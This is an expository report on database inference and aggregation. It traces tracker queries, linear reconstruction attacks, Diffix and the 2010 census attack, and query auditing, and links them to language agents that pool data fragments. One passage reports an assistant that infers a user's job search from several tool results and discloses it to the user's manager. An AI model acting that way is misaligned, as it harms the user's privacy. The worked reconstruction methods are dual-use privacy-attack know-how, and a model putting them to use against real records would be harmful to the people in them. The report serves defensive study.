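# Inference and aggregation: from statistical databases to language agents that hold partial data

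## What are the inference and aggregation problems, and why do they return with language agents?

The inference and aggregation problems in database security both arise when people who are allowed to read part of a database can use that part to work out something its owner meant to keep from them. The textbook *Security in Computing* traces the inference problem back to at least a 1970 publication. Census offices faced it when they released statistics while trying to protect the individual records behind them. In the late 1980s, designers of military databases took it up because their systems kept secret and unclassified records together. Since 2025, researchers have found it again in systems built from language models, where several programs each hold a piece of the data and can pass it to one another or to a common user.

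### Definitions

*Inference and Aggregation Issues In Secure Database Management Systems*, written by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center in 1996, defined the inference problem as preventing authorised users of a system from inferring information they have no authority to see. The aggregation problem arises when an owner rates a collection as more sensitive than any item in it. In data association, the link between two harmless items is secret, as with an employee's name and a salary figure. In cardinal aggregation, many items of one kind become sensitive together, as with an intelligence agency's full telephone book. A single incident can easily involve both problems, because inference is something a reader does and aggregation is a rating an owner gives.

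In an ordinary leak, called direct disclosure, a database returns the protected value itself in answer to a query. A query is a request for the records that meet some condition, or for a count, sum or average over them. A University of Waterloo lecture on database security gives the example of a query for the salary of every staff member whose surname is Adams or whose recorded sex is neither M nor F. If every record has one of the two letters, the second condition matches nobody and the answer is Adams's salary. The odd wording may get the query past a careless check, but this is still direct disclosure. In an inference, no answer contains the protected value, so the user has to deduce it, often with less than full certainty.

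The leak doesn't require a break-in, and an access log would show only permitted reads. Ashby and colleagues stress that the leak comes from the nature of the information and what it means in its setting, not from the failure of a security mechanism. They therefore name the insider, a user with permission to see some of the data but not all of it, as the main threat.

The problem is hard because a person can reason from many kinds of material. Ashby and colleagues, writing in 1996, list eleven, including the names of tables and columns, the absence of a record, a value that changes over time, common knowledge and common sense. Many researchers of the period adopted a "closed-world assumption", which counts only information inside the database and so covers the first seven kinds on the list. Ashby and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since a real adversary will also use the other four.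 Those four make up most of what this report calls outside knowledge, which is anything the person asking knows that did not come from the protected store.

### Agents, tool calls and retrieval

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, found that some authors apply it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require tools, planning or some control over what happens next. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines agents as programs that interact with their environment and take self-directed actions towards a goal set from outside. For shared data, the useful sense is a language agent, meaning a language model that calls tools, queries data and exchanges messages. It chooses an action, receives the result, and repeats until the task is done.

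A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to look anything up. Weber explains that in a tool call, the model writes the name of a function with suitable parameters, and the surrounding software executes the function and can add the result to the model's next prompt. That software also holds the passwords and access rights. It therefore checks permissions one call at a time, while the results of all the calls can accumulate in the model's prompt.

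Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model access to documents it never saw in training. Typically, software splits the documents into passages and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. When a question arrives, the software converts it the same way and adds the passages with the most similar vectors to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. Here the software alone chooses the passages, but in "agentic" RAG the model helps choose them and can retrieve more after reading the first batch.

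### The bank example

Suppose a bank runs three agents. Agent A helps the call centre and maps names to customer numbers. Agent B sends reminders and maps customer numbers to appointment times. Agent C plans the use of the branch and maps appointment times to desks. Each column below shows one agent's data store, which the other agents cannot open.

| Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Keller → 4471 | 4471 → Tuesday 10:00 | Tuesday 10:00 → mortgages |
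| Ruth Osei → 4472 | 4472 → Tuesday 10:30 | Tuesday 10:30 → debt counselling |
| Ines Marti → 4480 | 4480 → Tuesday 11:00 | Tuesday 11:00 → foreign currency |

Each agent holds a fragment, the part of the data that one agent or one tool result contains. Pooling means bringing fragments, or answers drawn from them, together in one place. Here, pooling takes three lookups. Agent A links "Ruth Osei" to 4472, agent B links 4472 to Tuesday at 10:30, and agent C links that time to debt counselling. Together, the lookups show that a named customer is seeking help with debt, a fact that no single table contains.

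No two fragments are enough to link Osei to debt counselling. A and B reveal that Osei has an appointment on Tuesday, which is true of plenty of people. B and C reveal that customer 4472 is going to debt counselling, but don't give the customer's name. A and C have no column in common, so they can't be joined.

That holds only for somebody who knows nothing else. A neighbour who has seen the number 4472 on one of Osei's envelopes doesn't need agent A, and somebody who has seen who uses which desk at the branch on Tuesday mornings doesn't need agent C. The bank has no record of who knows such things, so it cannot tell from its own tables how many fragments are safe to release.

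The conclusion can also be uncertain. If the bank books two desks at 10:30, the three tables leave two candidates for Osei's destination, and a reader with no other clue has an even chance of guessing correctly. Ashby and colleagues, following work at the research institute SRI, also count this as a route for inference when the likelihood exceeds the limit the owner considers acceptable.

Database researchers call the link between Osei's name and the desk a data association, and the deduction that recovers it an inference. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in language agents, calls this compositional leakage, which occurs when two or more answers, each harmless alone, disclose something sensitive in combination. The survey reserves "inference" for what a reader can deduce from a single response. Database researchers never made this distinction, and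 their broader meaning is more convenient for comparing old results with new.

The bank could stop all this by shutting down any one of the tables, but then, depending on the table, the call centre couldn't find customers, nobody would send reminders, or two customers would turn up at the same desk. Ashby and colleagues describe this conflict as a normal part of the work, because staff need the data to do their jobs and classifying everything as secret takes it away from them.

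### Four ways of pooling

The tables leave open who brings the fragments together. This matters because it determines who is in a position to notice.

In the simplest arrangement, one asker questions several agents. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) builds scenarios of this kind, in which the asker is an adversary and the agents hold separate tables. In its main example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has purchase records and another has insurance claims. Together, their answers show that a customer called John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and is probably watching for one. The agents in these scenarios know what sort of data the others hold but not the values. At the bank, agent C would be asked "which desk has the 10:30 on Tuesday?", which a receptionist might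 ask on any day. Only the querier, the person, account or agent that receives the answers, combines the fragments, and none of the three agents can see this happen unless they exchange information.

A single agent can also pool data by combining the results of its own tools. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares a weekly expense report. Its tools return a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card that identifies the lunch guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and a search for "non-compete validity". Without any attack, the agent concludes that the user may be looking for another job and includes this in the report, which goes to the user's manager. Qiao and colleagues count a case only if the conclusion is sensitive, no single tool result supports it, and some set of two or more results does.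 In the bank example, the equivalent would be one assistant with all three tables as tools. Asked to give reception a list of Tuesday's visitors, it adds where each of them is going. A filter that checks tool results one at a time would not catch this, because no single result supports the conclusion.

When several agents cooperate, they pass fragments of data to each other in messages. Delegating tasks to other agents is now ordinary; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes it among the examples in its definition of an AI agent. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes the basic pattern, in which one agent retrieves data from one source, a second retrieves data from another, and a third writes the combined answer. Even if both retrievals were authorized, somebody still has to decide whether the third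 agent may see both results, whether the user may see the answer, and whether the combination reveals something that neither source would reveal alone.

Checks on the final answer can miss sensitive data passed between agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent. Limiting each agent's leakage separately is not enough either. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures an agent's leakage by mutual information, roughly how much its output reduces uncertainty about the sensitive data it holds. Keeping this leakage small for every agent in a chain does not guarantee that it stays small for the whole chain, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier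 ones passed on.

The remaining arrangement needs only one store. Suppose agent B allows each account five lookups a day to stop anyone from copying the whole appointment book. Forty accounts can make two hundred lookups between them and merge the answers. A group of users, accounts or agents whose answers end up pooled is a coalition, whether or not anyone in it means harm. Forty branch assistants that write into one shared file would be a coalition. This problem is older than language agents. According to the University of Waterloo lecture, a database can keep a history of each user's queries and look for dangerous combinations, but this fails when users collude, and aggregation can also happen outside the database when people talk to each other.

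*Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) considers RAG services that many accounts share. If *k* accounts with *n* queries each against the same document index share every answer and choose each question based on all earlier answers, they see exactly what a single analyst with *kn* queries would see. A per-account limit therefore limits an analyst only if the accounts don't collude, and the service cannot observe whether they do.

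### What differs from human users

Tallam says the problem is not new, and points to statistical databases and to the handling of classified documents, where intelligence analysts call it the "mosaic effect". The case for treating agents separately rests on claims that they are fast, numerous, easy to copy and equipped with general knowledge. These claims are plausible but unproven, and some are stronger than others.

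Speed is the easiest difference to quantify. Many systems withdraw a permission by letting it expire after a fixed time. Tallam cites an analysis by Parakhin in which the number of unwanted accesses before expiry grows with the agent's speed multiplied by that waiting time. During a ten-minute wait, a clerk who makes one lookup a minute gets ten more, while an agent that makes a hundred a second gets 60,000. But speed by itself looks like a difference of degree, because people have been able to automate their queries for as long as databases have existed, and a data store can limit lookups by any user, human or agent.

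Copying makes it easier to enlarge a coalition. A human coalition needs recruits, and any of them may refuse or report the others. An agent can be copied instead, which takes computing time, and Burnat notes that accounts on commercial RAG services are also cheap. The older theory can treat a coalition of any size as one analyst with a larger allowance of queries, but someone has to specify the size. Burnat proposes a way to estimate it and concedes that accounts which deliberately vary their behaviour may defeat the estimate.

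A language model's general knowledge may further weaken the closed-world assumption, which was already doubtful in 1996. Suppose the bank replaces "debt counselling" in agent C's table with the abbreviation of the adviser's professional qualification. A clerk may not recognise the abbreviation, but a language model quite possibly will. General knowledge doesn't include facts about Ruth Osei, however, and a confident guess about her can be wrong. How much this knowledge adds to what a model can infer has to be measured.

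Tallam also describes some differences that have less to do with quantity. A neural network combines the sources, and nobody has formally specified its behaviour. The agent may discover sources as it goes, so an administrator cannot always list the risky combinations beforehand. The person who receives the answer may not know what went into it.

The older work also assumed that somebody wanted the secret. Neither the assistant with the expense report nor its user was trying to learn it. Qiao and colleagues suggest, as one plausible reason, that the assistant combines the fragments because training rewards complete and helpful answers. Their test cases are synthetic, so they don't show how often this happens in systems people use.

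## How can permitted statistics reveal one person's record?

The bank's agents answered questions about individual customers. A more careful owner might let them give out only totals and averages, which seems much safer because nobody's salary appears in a total. *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989) calls such a system a statistical database. Its users can retrieve only aggregate statistics, such as a count or a mean, for a subset of the records. The user chooses the subset by stating a condition, such as "women over 40", and the matching records are the query set.

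### The size rule and the tracker

The most obvious weakness is a query that matches only one person. Adam and Wortmann imagine a researcher who knows that Mr X is 42 and works for a company called ABC. If a count shows only one such man in a hospital's database, the researcher can ask how many 42-year-old men at ABC have schizophrenia, and the answer, 1 or 0, reveals whether Mr X has it.

The database refuses any query that matches fewer than *k* records. It also has to refuse queries that match all or nearly all records, because a user could otherwise find Mr X's value by subtracting the total for everybody except him from the total for everybody. In a database of *n* records, the query-set-size rule therefore permits an answer only when the query matches at least *k* and at most *n* − *k* records.

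Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that this rule hardly protects anyone. They used an invented database of twelve people at a university, with salaries in thousands of dollars:

| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | 20 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | 15 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 |
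| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | 15 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | 18 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | 22 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | 10 |
| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | 18 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | 3 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | 20 |
| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | 3 |

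Let *k* be 2, so that the database answers only queries that match between two and ten records. Somebody who wants Dodd's salary, and knows that she is a woman and a computer science professor, can't ask for it directly, because only one record matches that description. But the database allows two other queries. The salaries of all five women add up to $90K, and the salaries of the four women who are not computer science professors add up to $75K. Dodd earns the difference, $15K. Subtracting the counts first (5 − 4 = 1) confirms that nobody else fits her description.

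The condition "women who are not computer science professors" is a tracker, a query condition that lets a user compute a forbidden statistic from permitted ones. Denning and colleagues credit the idea to Jan Schlörer, who had used it for counts. The user splits the description of the target into two parts, *A* ("woman") and *B* ("computer science professor"), and subtracts the answer for "*A* but not *B*" from the answer for *A*. If those two query sets are too small, the user can pad both with the same irrelevant records, which cancel in the subtraction.

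This requires knowing enough about Dodd to single her out. A person who knows only that she is a woman in computer science finds two records, Dodd's and Irons's, with salaries that add up to $18K, and can't tell how much each woman earns. Irons could work out Dodd's salary by subtracting her own from the total.

Suppose that two agents answer questions about this payroll, one for the equality office and one for the heads of department. The querier asks one agent what the women earn in total and asks the other for that total without the computer science professors. Both queries are well inside the size rule and are ones an honest administrator might make, so neither agent notices anything odd. Query auditing, which checks what a reply would reveal when combined with earlier replies, could catch the pair only if the agents shared their logs. Adam and Wortmann had already noted this difficulty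 in databases spread over several sites, where every site has to run the controls and each user's query records are hard to bring together.

### One tracker for the whole database

An individual tracker works for one target. Denning and colleagues also found a general tracker, a single condition that a user can apply to anyone in the database without already knowing the data. Any condition *T* works if it matches at least 2*k* and at most *n* − 2*k* records. In this database, that range is four to eight records, so "male", which matches seven, qualifies.

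Write q(*X*) for the total over the records that match *X*. For any target condition *C* that matches too few records, the forbidden total is:

q(*C*) = q(*C* or *T*) + q(*C* or not *T*) − [q(*T*) + q(not *T*)]

The bracket is the total for the whole database, because everyone either matches *T* or doesn't. Together, the two terms before it count the people in *C* twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the bracket leaves the total for *C*.

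For Dodd, the bracket is the men's $104K plus the women's $90K, or $194K. "Dodd or male" matches eight records and gives $119K. "Dodd or not male" is simply all the women, $90K. So her salary is 119 + 90 − 194 = 15. (Because Dodd is a woman, the women's total cancels, and 119 − 104 would have been enough. The full formula is needed when *C* contains people on both sides of *T*.)

The size condition ensures that all of these queries are permitted. If *C* is forbidden because it has fewer than *k* records, adding it to a *T* of at most *n* − 2*k* records cannot produce a set larger than *n* − *k*. The same holds for "not *T*", which also has between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* records. If *C* is forbidden because it has too many records, the user computes the total for everyone outside *C* and subtracts it from the total for the whole database.

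The owner could raise *k*. No general tracker exists once *k* exceeds a quarter of *n*, but Denning and colleagues use two conditions together, one contained in the other, and this works for *k* up to a third of *n*. With *k* = 4, the database answers only queries that match four to eight of its twelve records, which makes it a poor source of statistics. They still recover the amount of Dodd's political donations, $50.

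Trackers are also easy to find. A general tracker always exists if *n* is at least 4*k* and the records fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes. Schlörer had calculated that if all values in a category are equally likely, often more than 99% of the possible query sets are trackers, so an attacker can usually find one by guessing. The more varied the people in a database are, the more interesting its statistics are, but the more likely it is to have a tracker.

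### Equations and ranges

A tracker is a special case of a more general method, solving a system of linear equations. Every total is a linear equation whose unknowns are the individual values, and a user who collects enough independent equations can solve for all of them. Even with too few equations, the answers can confine a value to a range. Adam and Wortmann count this as partial disclosure, because the user gets a better estimate than before but not the exact figure.

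*Lower Level Inference Control in Statistical Database Systems* (Lipton and Wong, 1984) gives an example with four employees, Dalton, Jones, Rankin and Smith. The database withholds individual salaries but publishes three statistics: the four salaries total 100, the two men (Jones and Rankin) earn 19 on average, and the two programmers (Jones and Smith) earn 23 on average. Jones and Rankin therefore earn 38 together, and Jones and Smith earn 46 together. Subtracting both sums from 100 leaves 16, but this subtracts Jones's salary twice, so Dalton earns 16 more than Jones. Since salaries can't be negative, Jones earns between 0 and 38, and Dalton earns between 16 and 54.

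That is a wide range, but outside knowledge narrows it quickly. A reader who knows that nobody at the firm earns less than 15 can infer that Jones earns between 15 and 23, and Dalton between 31 and 39. Jones knows that he earns 20, so even without knowing the minimum he can work out that Dalton earns 36, and then work out everyone else's salary.

With four people, the attacker can do this by hand. With thousands, the attacker uses linear programming, a standard method for finding values that satisfy many linear equations and inequalities at once. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) treats released statistics as a system of approximate equations that the attacker tries to solve for the secret values. Such attacks work even against databases that deliberately give slightly wrong answers.

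### How much error is enough?

Random error, or noise, spoils simple subtraction. If each salary total may be off by several thousand dollars, 90 minus 75 no longer gives Dodd's exact salary. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large the errors must be to protect individual records. Their result limits how many accurate statistics can be published safely.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with a simple model. A database holds *n* people, and each has one secret bit, 1 or 0. At the bank, the bit might record whether a customer is in debt counselling. The attacker knows every customer's other attributes and wants to learn the bits. In each query, the attacker uses those attributes to pick out a group and asks how many of its members have a 1. The attacker can't ask about a customer by name, and every answer may be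 wrong by up to *E* people.

Suppose first that the attacker asks about every possible group, which takes 2ⁿ queries, and then looks for a list of *n* bits that fits every answer to within *E*. At least one exists, since the true list fits. The theorem is that any list that fits is wrong about at most 4*E* people. With 100 customers and errors of up to five, the attacker's list is right about at least 80 of them.

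Suppose a candidate list is wrong about more than 20 of the 100 customers. Then either more than ten of them have a 0 on the list and a 1 in reality, or more than ten have a 1 on the list and a 0 in reality. In the first case, the attacker asked about every group, so one of the queries was about exactly these customers. The true answer is at least eleven, and the database is never off by more than five, so it replied with at least six. The candidate list gives an answer of zero, which is more than five away from the reply, so the list doesn't fit. The same argument works in the second case. The attacker doesn't need to know which query eliminated the list.

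For 100 customers, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ queries, which is too many to be practical. Dinur and Nissim's practical version asks about randomly chosen groups and needs only a number of queries proportional to *n*. Linear programming then finds values between 0 and 1 that fit the answers, and the attacker rounds each value to 0 or 1. This version needs more accurate answers, with errors of at most *E*, where *E* is well below √*n*. The limit involves a square root because a list that is wrong about *m* people shifts the answer to a random query by something like √*m*, since the mistakes inside the group partly cancel. If the noise is smaller than that shift, some query will rule out the list, so the remaining lists are wrong about at most roughly *E*² people.

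For a database of 10,000 people, √*n* is 100, or 1% of the records. For a million people, it is 1,000, or 0.1%. So an error that would satisfy almost any statistician can be far too small to protect the records.

Both versions of the attack work by elimination. Each answer rules out the candidate lists that disagree with it by more than the permitted error, and a more accurate answer rules out more of them. After enough answers, every remaining list is nearly the true one and exposes almost everybody at once. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues quote a textbook's summary that "overly accurate answers to too many questions" destroy privacy. Large errors in some answers don't prevent the attack, which remains efficient when only three quarters of the answers are accurate.

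The result holds only for queries that cut across the population in sufficiently varied ways, and some common kinds, such as histograms, do not. Errors above √*n* also don't necessarily make a database private. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues give the example of a database that answers queries using a random half of its records. No attacker can recover three quarters of the bits, since half of them weren't used in the answers, but the people in the chosen half may have no protection. Differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any output, grew directly out of this work.

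### Diffix

*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2018) tested whether the attack described by the theorem would work in practice against Diffix, a commercial product that let analysts run unlimited statistical queries on a private database. Its maker, the startup Aircloak, had offered prizes for successful attacks.

Diffix added noise for every condition in a query, so the natural way to specify a random group, listing its members, would have added a lot of noise. Cohen and Nissim instead used arithmetic to select the group. A typical query doubled each customer's number, raised the result to the power 0.7, and included the customer if a certain digit after the decimal point was below 5. This single condition picks about half the customers in a way that is unrelated to their loans.

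Cohen and Nissim attacked a real dataset of 827 loans from a Czech bank to learn whether each loan had a particular status. They took a range of customer numbers that contained 73 loans and asked 3,500 queries. The noise in the answers had a standard deviation of 4, well below the square root of 73 (about 8.5). Linear programming recovered every status correctly. They repeated this on ranges with 110, 130 and 142 loans, bringing the total to 455 loans without a mistake. In a simulation with 100 records and the same noise, about 1,150 queries were enough for 95% accuracy and about 2,050 for 99%.

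The attack required a list of customer numbers in advance, but the same method can help find them. In another simulation, Cohen and Nissim used it to test 100 possible numbers and identified eleven of the twelve that belonged to customers, with no false alarms. A coalition could also have split the 3,500 queries among its accounts.

Aircloak responded by forbidding mathematical functions on columns that identify individuals. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (2020), by Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, describes how Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got around this in 2020 on a dataset of taxi rides. They used the latitude of the pick-up point, which Diffix didn't treat as identifying, and recovered whether passengers had paid by card or in cash with over 95% accuracy. They also recovered about 90% of social security numbers in full by attacking one digit at a time. Aircloak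 then restricted the query language again. Each repair blocked one way of choosing random groups, but somebody could still find another.

### The 2010 census

The US Census Bureau carried out the largest demonstration by attacking its own published statistics. For the 2010 census, it had swapped some households' records between places and then published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. It was far stricter about individual records because it assumed that tables were safer, and it released only a sample of those records, for areas of at least 100,000 people.

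In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), Abowd, Adams and colleagues, most of them current or former Census Bureau staff, tried to turn the published tables back into individual records. The easiest case is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table gives the person's race, another the sex and age group, and a third the ethnicity, so together they describe a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. For larger blocks, the researchers used software to search for a set of records that would reproduce all the published counts, and for a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, exactly one set of sixteen records does so.

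A reconstruction is of little use if many others fit the published tables equally well. Abowd and colleagues calculated, for each block, the largest share of records on which two valid reconstructions could differ. Using 34 sets of tables, they found that this share was zero in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, so only one reconstruction was possible for each of those blocks. An outsider can identify these blocks by doing the same calculation from public data. Across the whole country, two valid reconstructions could differ on at most about 20% of records. These figures use 38 age groups, some of which span more than one year.

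A reconstructed record has no name. To attach names, Abowd and colleagues matched the records by block, sex and age to lists of people, including commercial data from around 2010. They then checked the race and ethnicity they had inferred against the confidential census responses. The perfectly reconstructed blocks included 3.4 million people who were the only one of their sex and age group on the block and also differed from the block's most common race and ethnicity. The inference was right for 95% of them.

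### What the census result shows

Critics have disputed every step of this. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected that practically infinitely many reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would give people different identities. The uniqueness calculation largely resolves this objection for age groups in the 70% of blocks, but not for exact ages or for the remaining blocks, where about two thirds of the population live.

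Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, took almost the opposite view of reconstruction. They argued that it is so easy that the Bureau could not blame advances in computing. In one Manhattan block, the tables show 44 white women aged 22 to 24, of whom 43 are not Hispanic, so one is. This is the same subtraction the tracker uses, and they estimate that it can rebuild the sex, age group, race and ethnicity of over 90% of the population. It is strange for critics to concede that the tables revealed the records. But they add that the attacker recovers the records only as they stand after swapping, and that no one has documented a real person being identified from these tables.

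Their stronger objection is that the Bureau's check can confirm names assigned at random. The Bureau had earlier reported that it could match 97% of people to a name and confirm about 78% of those matches. But only 17.4% of people are unique by sex and age group on their block. If ten white, non-Hispanic women aged 22 to 24 live on a block, software can assign their ten names at random and the Bureau's check will confirm all ten, because the records are identical and the identifier used in the check came from the list of names. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, similarly argues that the Bureau mistook ordinary statistical inference for an attack. If nearly everyone on a block is white, guessing "white" will usually be right, with or without reconstruction. Francis also helped to design Diffix, but that doesn't invalidate his argument.

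These objections seem right about the headline percentages, but they are much weaker for the 3.4 million people. Each of those people is unique by sex and age group, so the software had no identical records to shuffle. Each also differs from the majority on the block, so guessing the majority's answer would have been wrong every time. Abowd and colleagues checked against the original responses, so the 95% figure means that swapping had protected few of these people. The remaining claim is smaller than the Bureau's early ones. It covers about 1% of the population and two attributes, race and ethnicity, that many people don't regard as secret. Abowd and colleagues reply that the method would work equally well on other attributes, such as whether a child is adopted. They didn't reconstruct any of those, and Muralidhar and Ruggles doubt that the tables are detailed enough to allow it.

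The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, but it may not be able to use it again. Wang (2026) reports in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that a new order bans the Bureau from protecting its statistics with noise. In *An American privacy emergency*, Dwork (2026), one of the inventors of differential privacy, objects that the order forces the Bureau back to methods from the early 1970s. She expects less useful or fewer statistics, weaker protection, or both. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that Bureau officials have since conceded that they will be unable to publish some data. This is what we would expect from Dinur and Nissim's result, because an agency that may not make its answers less accurate can protect records only by giving fewer answers.

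## Can a system refuse the query that completes the picture?

The size rule applies to each query separately, so it allows both totals that together expose Dodd's salary. An obvious fix is to record each user's queries and refuse any whose answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a confidential value. One clear advantage of refusal over noise is that every answer users get is exact.

### Limiting the overlap

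*Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) describes a database of nine political donors that gives out only totals for groups of three. The three donors in the sugar industry gave $120K in total, and the three in the north-east gave $90K. Two donors belong to both groups. The third north-east donor is in the steel business and gave $60K. It can work out that the two shared donors gave $30K together, so the remaining sugar donor gave $90K.

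This works because the two groups are nearly identical. Dobkin and colleagues therefore studied a limit on overlap, under which every query must match exactly *k* records and no two queries may have more than *r* records in common. They proved that a user who already knows *l* of the values needs at least this many queries to find another:

1 + (*k* − *l* − 1) / *r*

To isolate one value, the user has to cancel all the other unknown values, and a value can cancel only if it occurs in at least two queries. The first query covers *k* records. All of them except the target and the *l* whose values are already known must appear again in later queries, and each later query can repeat at most *r* of them.

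The guarantee holds, but it is weak. If each query covers a group of 100 records, any two groups share at most ten, and the attacker has no prior knowledge, the attacker needs at least eleven queries to work out an individual value. Adam and Wortmann concluded that, for typical group sizes and overlaps, this requirement does not hinder an attacker in practice.

A user can work out one person's salary even when any two queries may have at most one record in common. Suppose each query must cover three people, and the user wants to know what one of seven colleagues earns. The user arranges the other six in two rows of three and asks for the total salary of each row. The user then asks for the total of each column, adding the target to the two people in it. Together, the three column totals include the target's salary three times and everyone else's once, so subtracting the two row totals leaves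 three times the target's salary. For groups of 100, the same method requires 199 queries and a database of at least 9,901 people.

Honest users also lose access to many statistics. A hospital could not release both a figure for all its patients and one for those who had a particular treatment, because the second group is part of the first.

### Auditing the whole history

Comparing queries in pairs misses anything that takes more than two of them. Adam and Wortmann give an example with five people, whose values are *x*₁ to *x*₅, and four totals:

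- *x*₁ + *x*₂
- *x*₃ + *x*₄
- *x*₁ + *x*₃ + *x*₅
- *x*₂ + *x*₄ + *x*₅

No two of these share more than one person. But the last two totals minus the first two leave exactly twice *x*₅.

Query auditing examines the whole query history. In 1982 Chin and Özsoyoğlu designed an "audit expert" for sum queries. It stores each answered query as a row of ones and zeros, with one column per person, and combines the rows as one would to solve simultaneous equations. If some combination leaves a row with a single non-zero entry, the user can compute that person's value. Before answering a new query, the software provisionally adds its row and refuses the query if such a combination appears. It would answer the first three queries in the example and refuse the fourth. It would also refuse the second of the two queries about Dodd.

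The algebra also limits how much the database can ever release. In a database of *n* people, *n* independent totals determine everybody's value, so the auditor can release at most *n* − 1. For the twelve-person payroll the limit is eleven, and after that a user can get only figures that follow from earlier answers.

Checking a new query takes time proportional to *n*². For 10,000 people that is roughly 100 million steps, which was a serious burden in 1982 but is trivial now. A million people would take a trillion steps. The order of the queries also matters, because answering one can force the auditor to refuse several others later. Chin and Özsoyoğlu showed that choosing which queries to answer to release as much harmless information as possible is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

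Adam and Wortmann's 1989 comparison puts the costs side by side:

| Control | Can a user still find an exact value? | Harmless information lost | Work for each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size rule | Yes | High | Low |
| Overlap limit | Yes, unless the database permits very few queries | Very high | Very high for large databases |
| Auditing of sums | No | Moderate | Very high for large databases |

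None of the three stops a user from narrowing a value to a range, as in the example of Dalton and Jones. Adam and Wortmann thought auditing might still protect people better in practice than in theory, because an attacker has to know exactly who is in each query set and few users would. However, an agent with access to the staff directory would have that information.

### Yes/no attributes

The audit expert treats a salary as if it could be any number. When the secret is a yes or a no, there are fewer possibilities, and the same check can miss a disclosure. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give a small example that we can apply to the bank. Exactly one of customers W, X and Y is in debt counselling. So is exactly one of Y and Z, and exactly one of X and Z.

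X and Y both have the opposite status to Z, so they have the same status as each other. They can't both be in counselling, because the first group contains only one customer who is. So neither is, and W and Z both are. Three innocuous counts have therefore revealed the status of all four people. The deduction relies on each person being either in counselling or not. If the unknowns were salaries, these three equations would have infinitely many solutions and wouldn't determine anyone's salary.

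Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved that deciding whether a set of such counts reveals any customer's value is coNP-complete. To be certain that a value is exposed, an auditor has to rule out every assignment of yes and no to all the customers in which that value is different, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The auditor would have to do this before each answer.

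They also found a quick, cautious test. Suppose every customer has a partner with the opposite value who appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping their values would change none of the answers, so the answers can't reveal either value. An auditor can follow the rule of answering only while every customer has such a partner, but it will refuse some harmless queries.

This test has to look at the secret values, and it is hard to see how a useful auditor for yes/no data could avoid doing so, because any count might expose somebody. If a user asks how many of two customers are in counselling, the answer could be two, which would expose both. An auditor that refused whenever an answer *could* be revealing would refuse every query, so Shmatikov suggests that it consider the actual data, but this creates a different leak.

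### Refusals that disclose

Suppose a user asks for the highest of three salaries and learns that max(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = 5. The user then asks for max(*x*₁, *x*₂). If one of these two people earns 5, the answer is 5 again and doesn't reveal which of them earns it, so the auditor gives it. If neither does, the answer would be lower and would reveal that *x*₃ = 5, so the auditor refuses. A user who knows how the auditor works can therefore infer from the refusal that *x*₃ = 5.

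Kobbi Nissim's example, which Shmatikov also presents, is worse. A user knows that three salaries add up to 15, and the auditor refuses to give the highest. A maximum above 5 would not show who earns it, but a maximum of exactly 5 would show that all three people earn 5. The refusal therefore discloses all three salaries.

This is easier when the auditor records only the queries it answers. In another of Nissim's examples, values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor is meant to stop users from learning any of them to within 1. It refuses to give *d*₁ + *d*₂, from which the user can infer that both values are close to 0 or both are close to 100. The user then asks for *d*₂ + *d*₃, and the auditor, which has no record of the refusal, answers 50. This rules out a *d*₂ near 100, so *d*₁ and *d*₂ are at most 1, and *d*₃ lies between 49 and 50.

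The bank could make this mistake without any mathematics. If agent C names the desk for mortgage and foreign currency appointments but declines to discuss "sensitive appointments", anyone it refuses can infer that the appointment is for debt counselling.

### Deciding without the true answer

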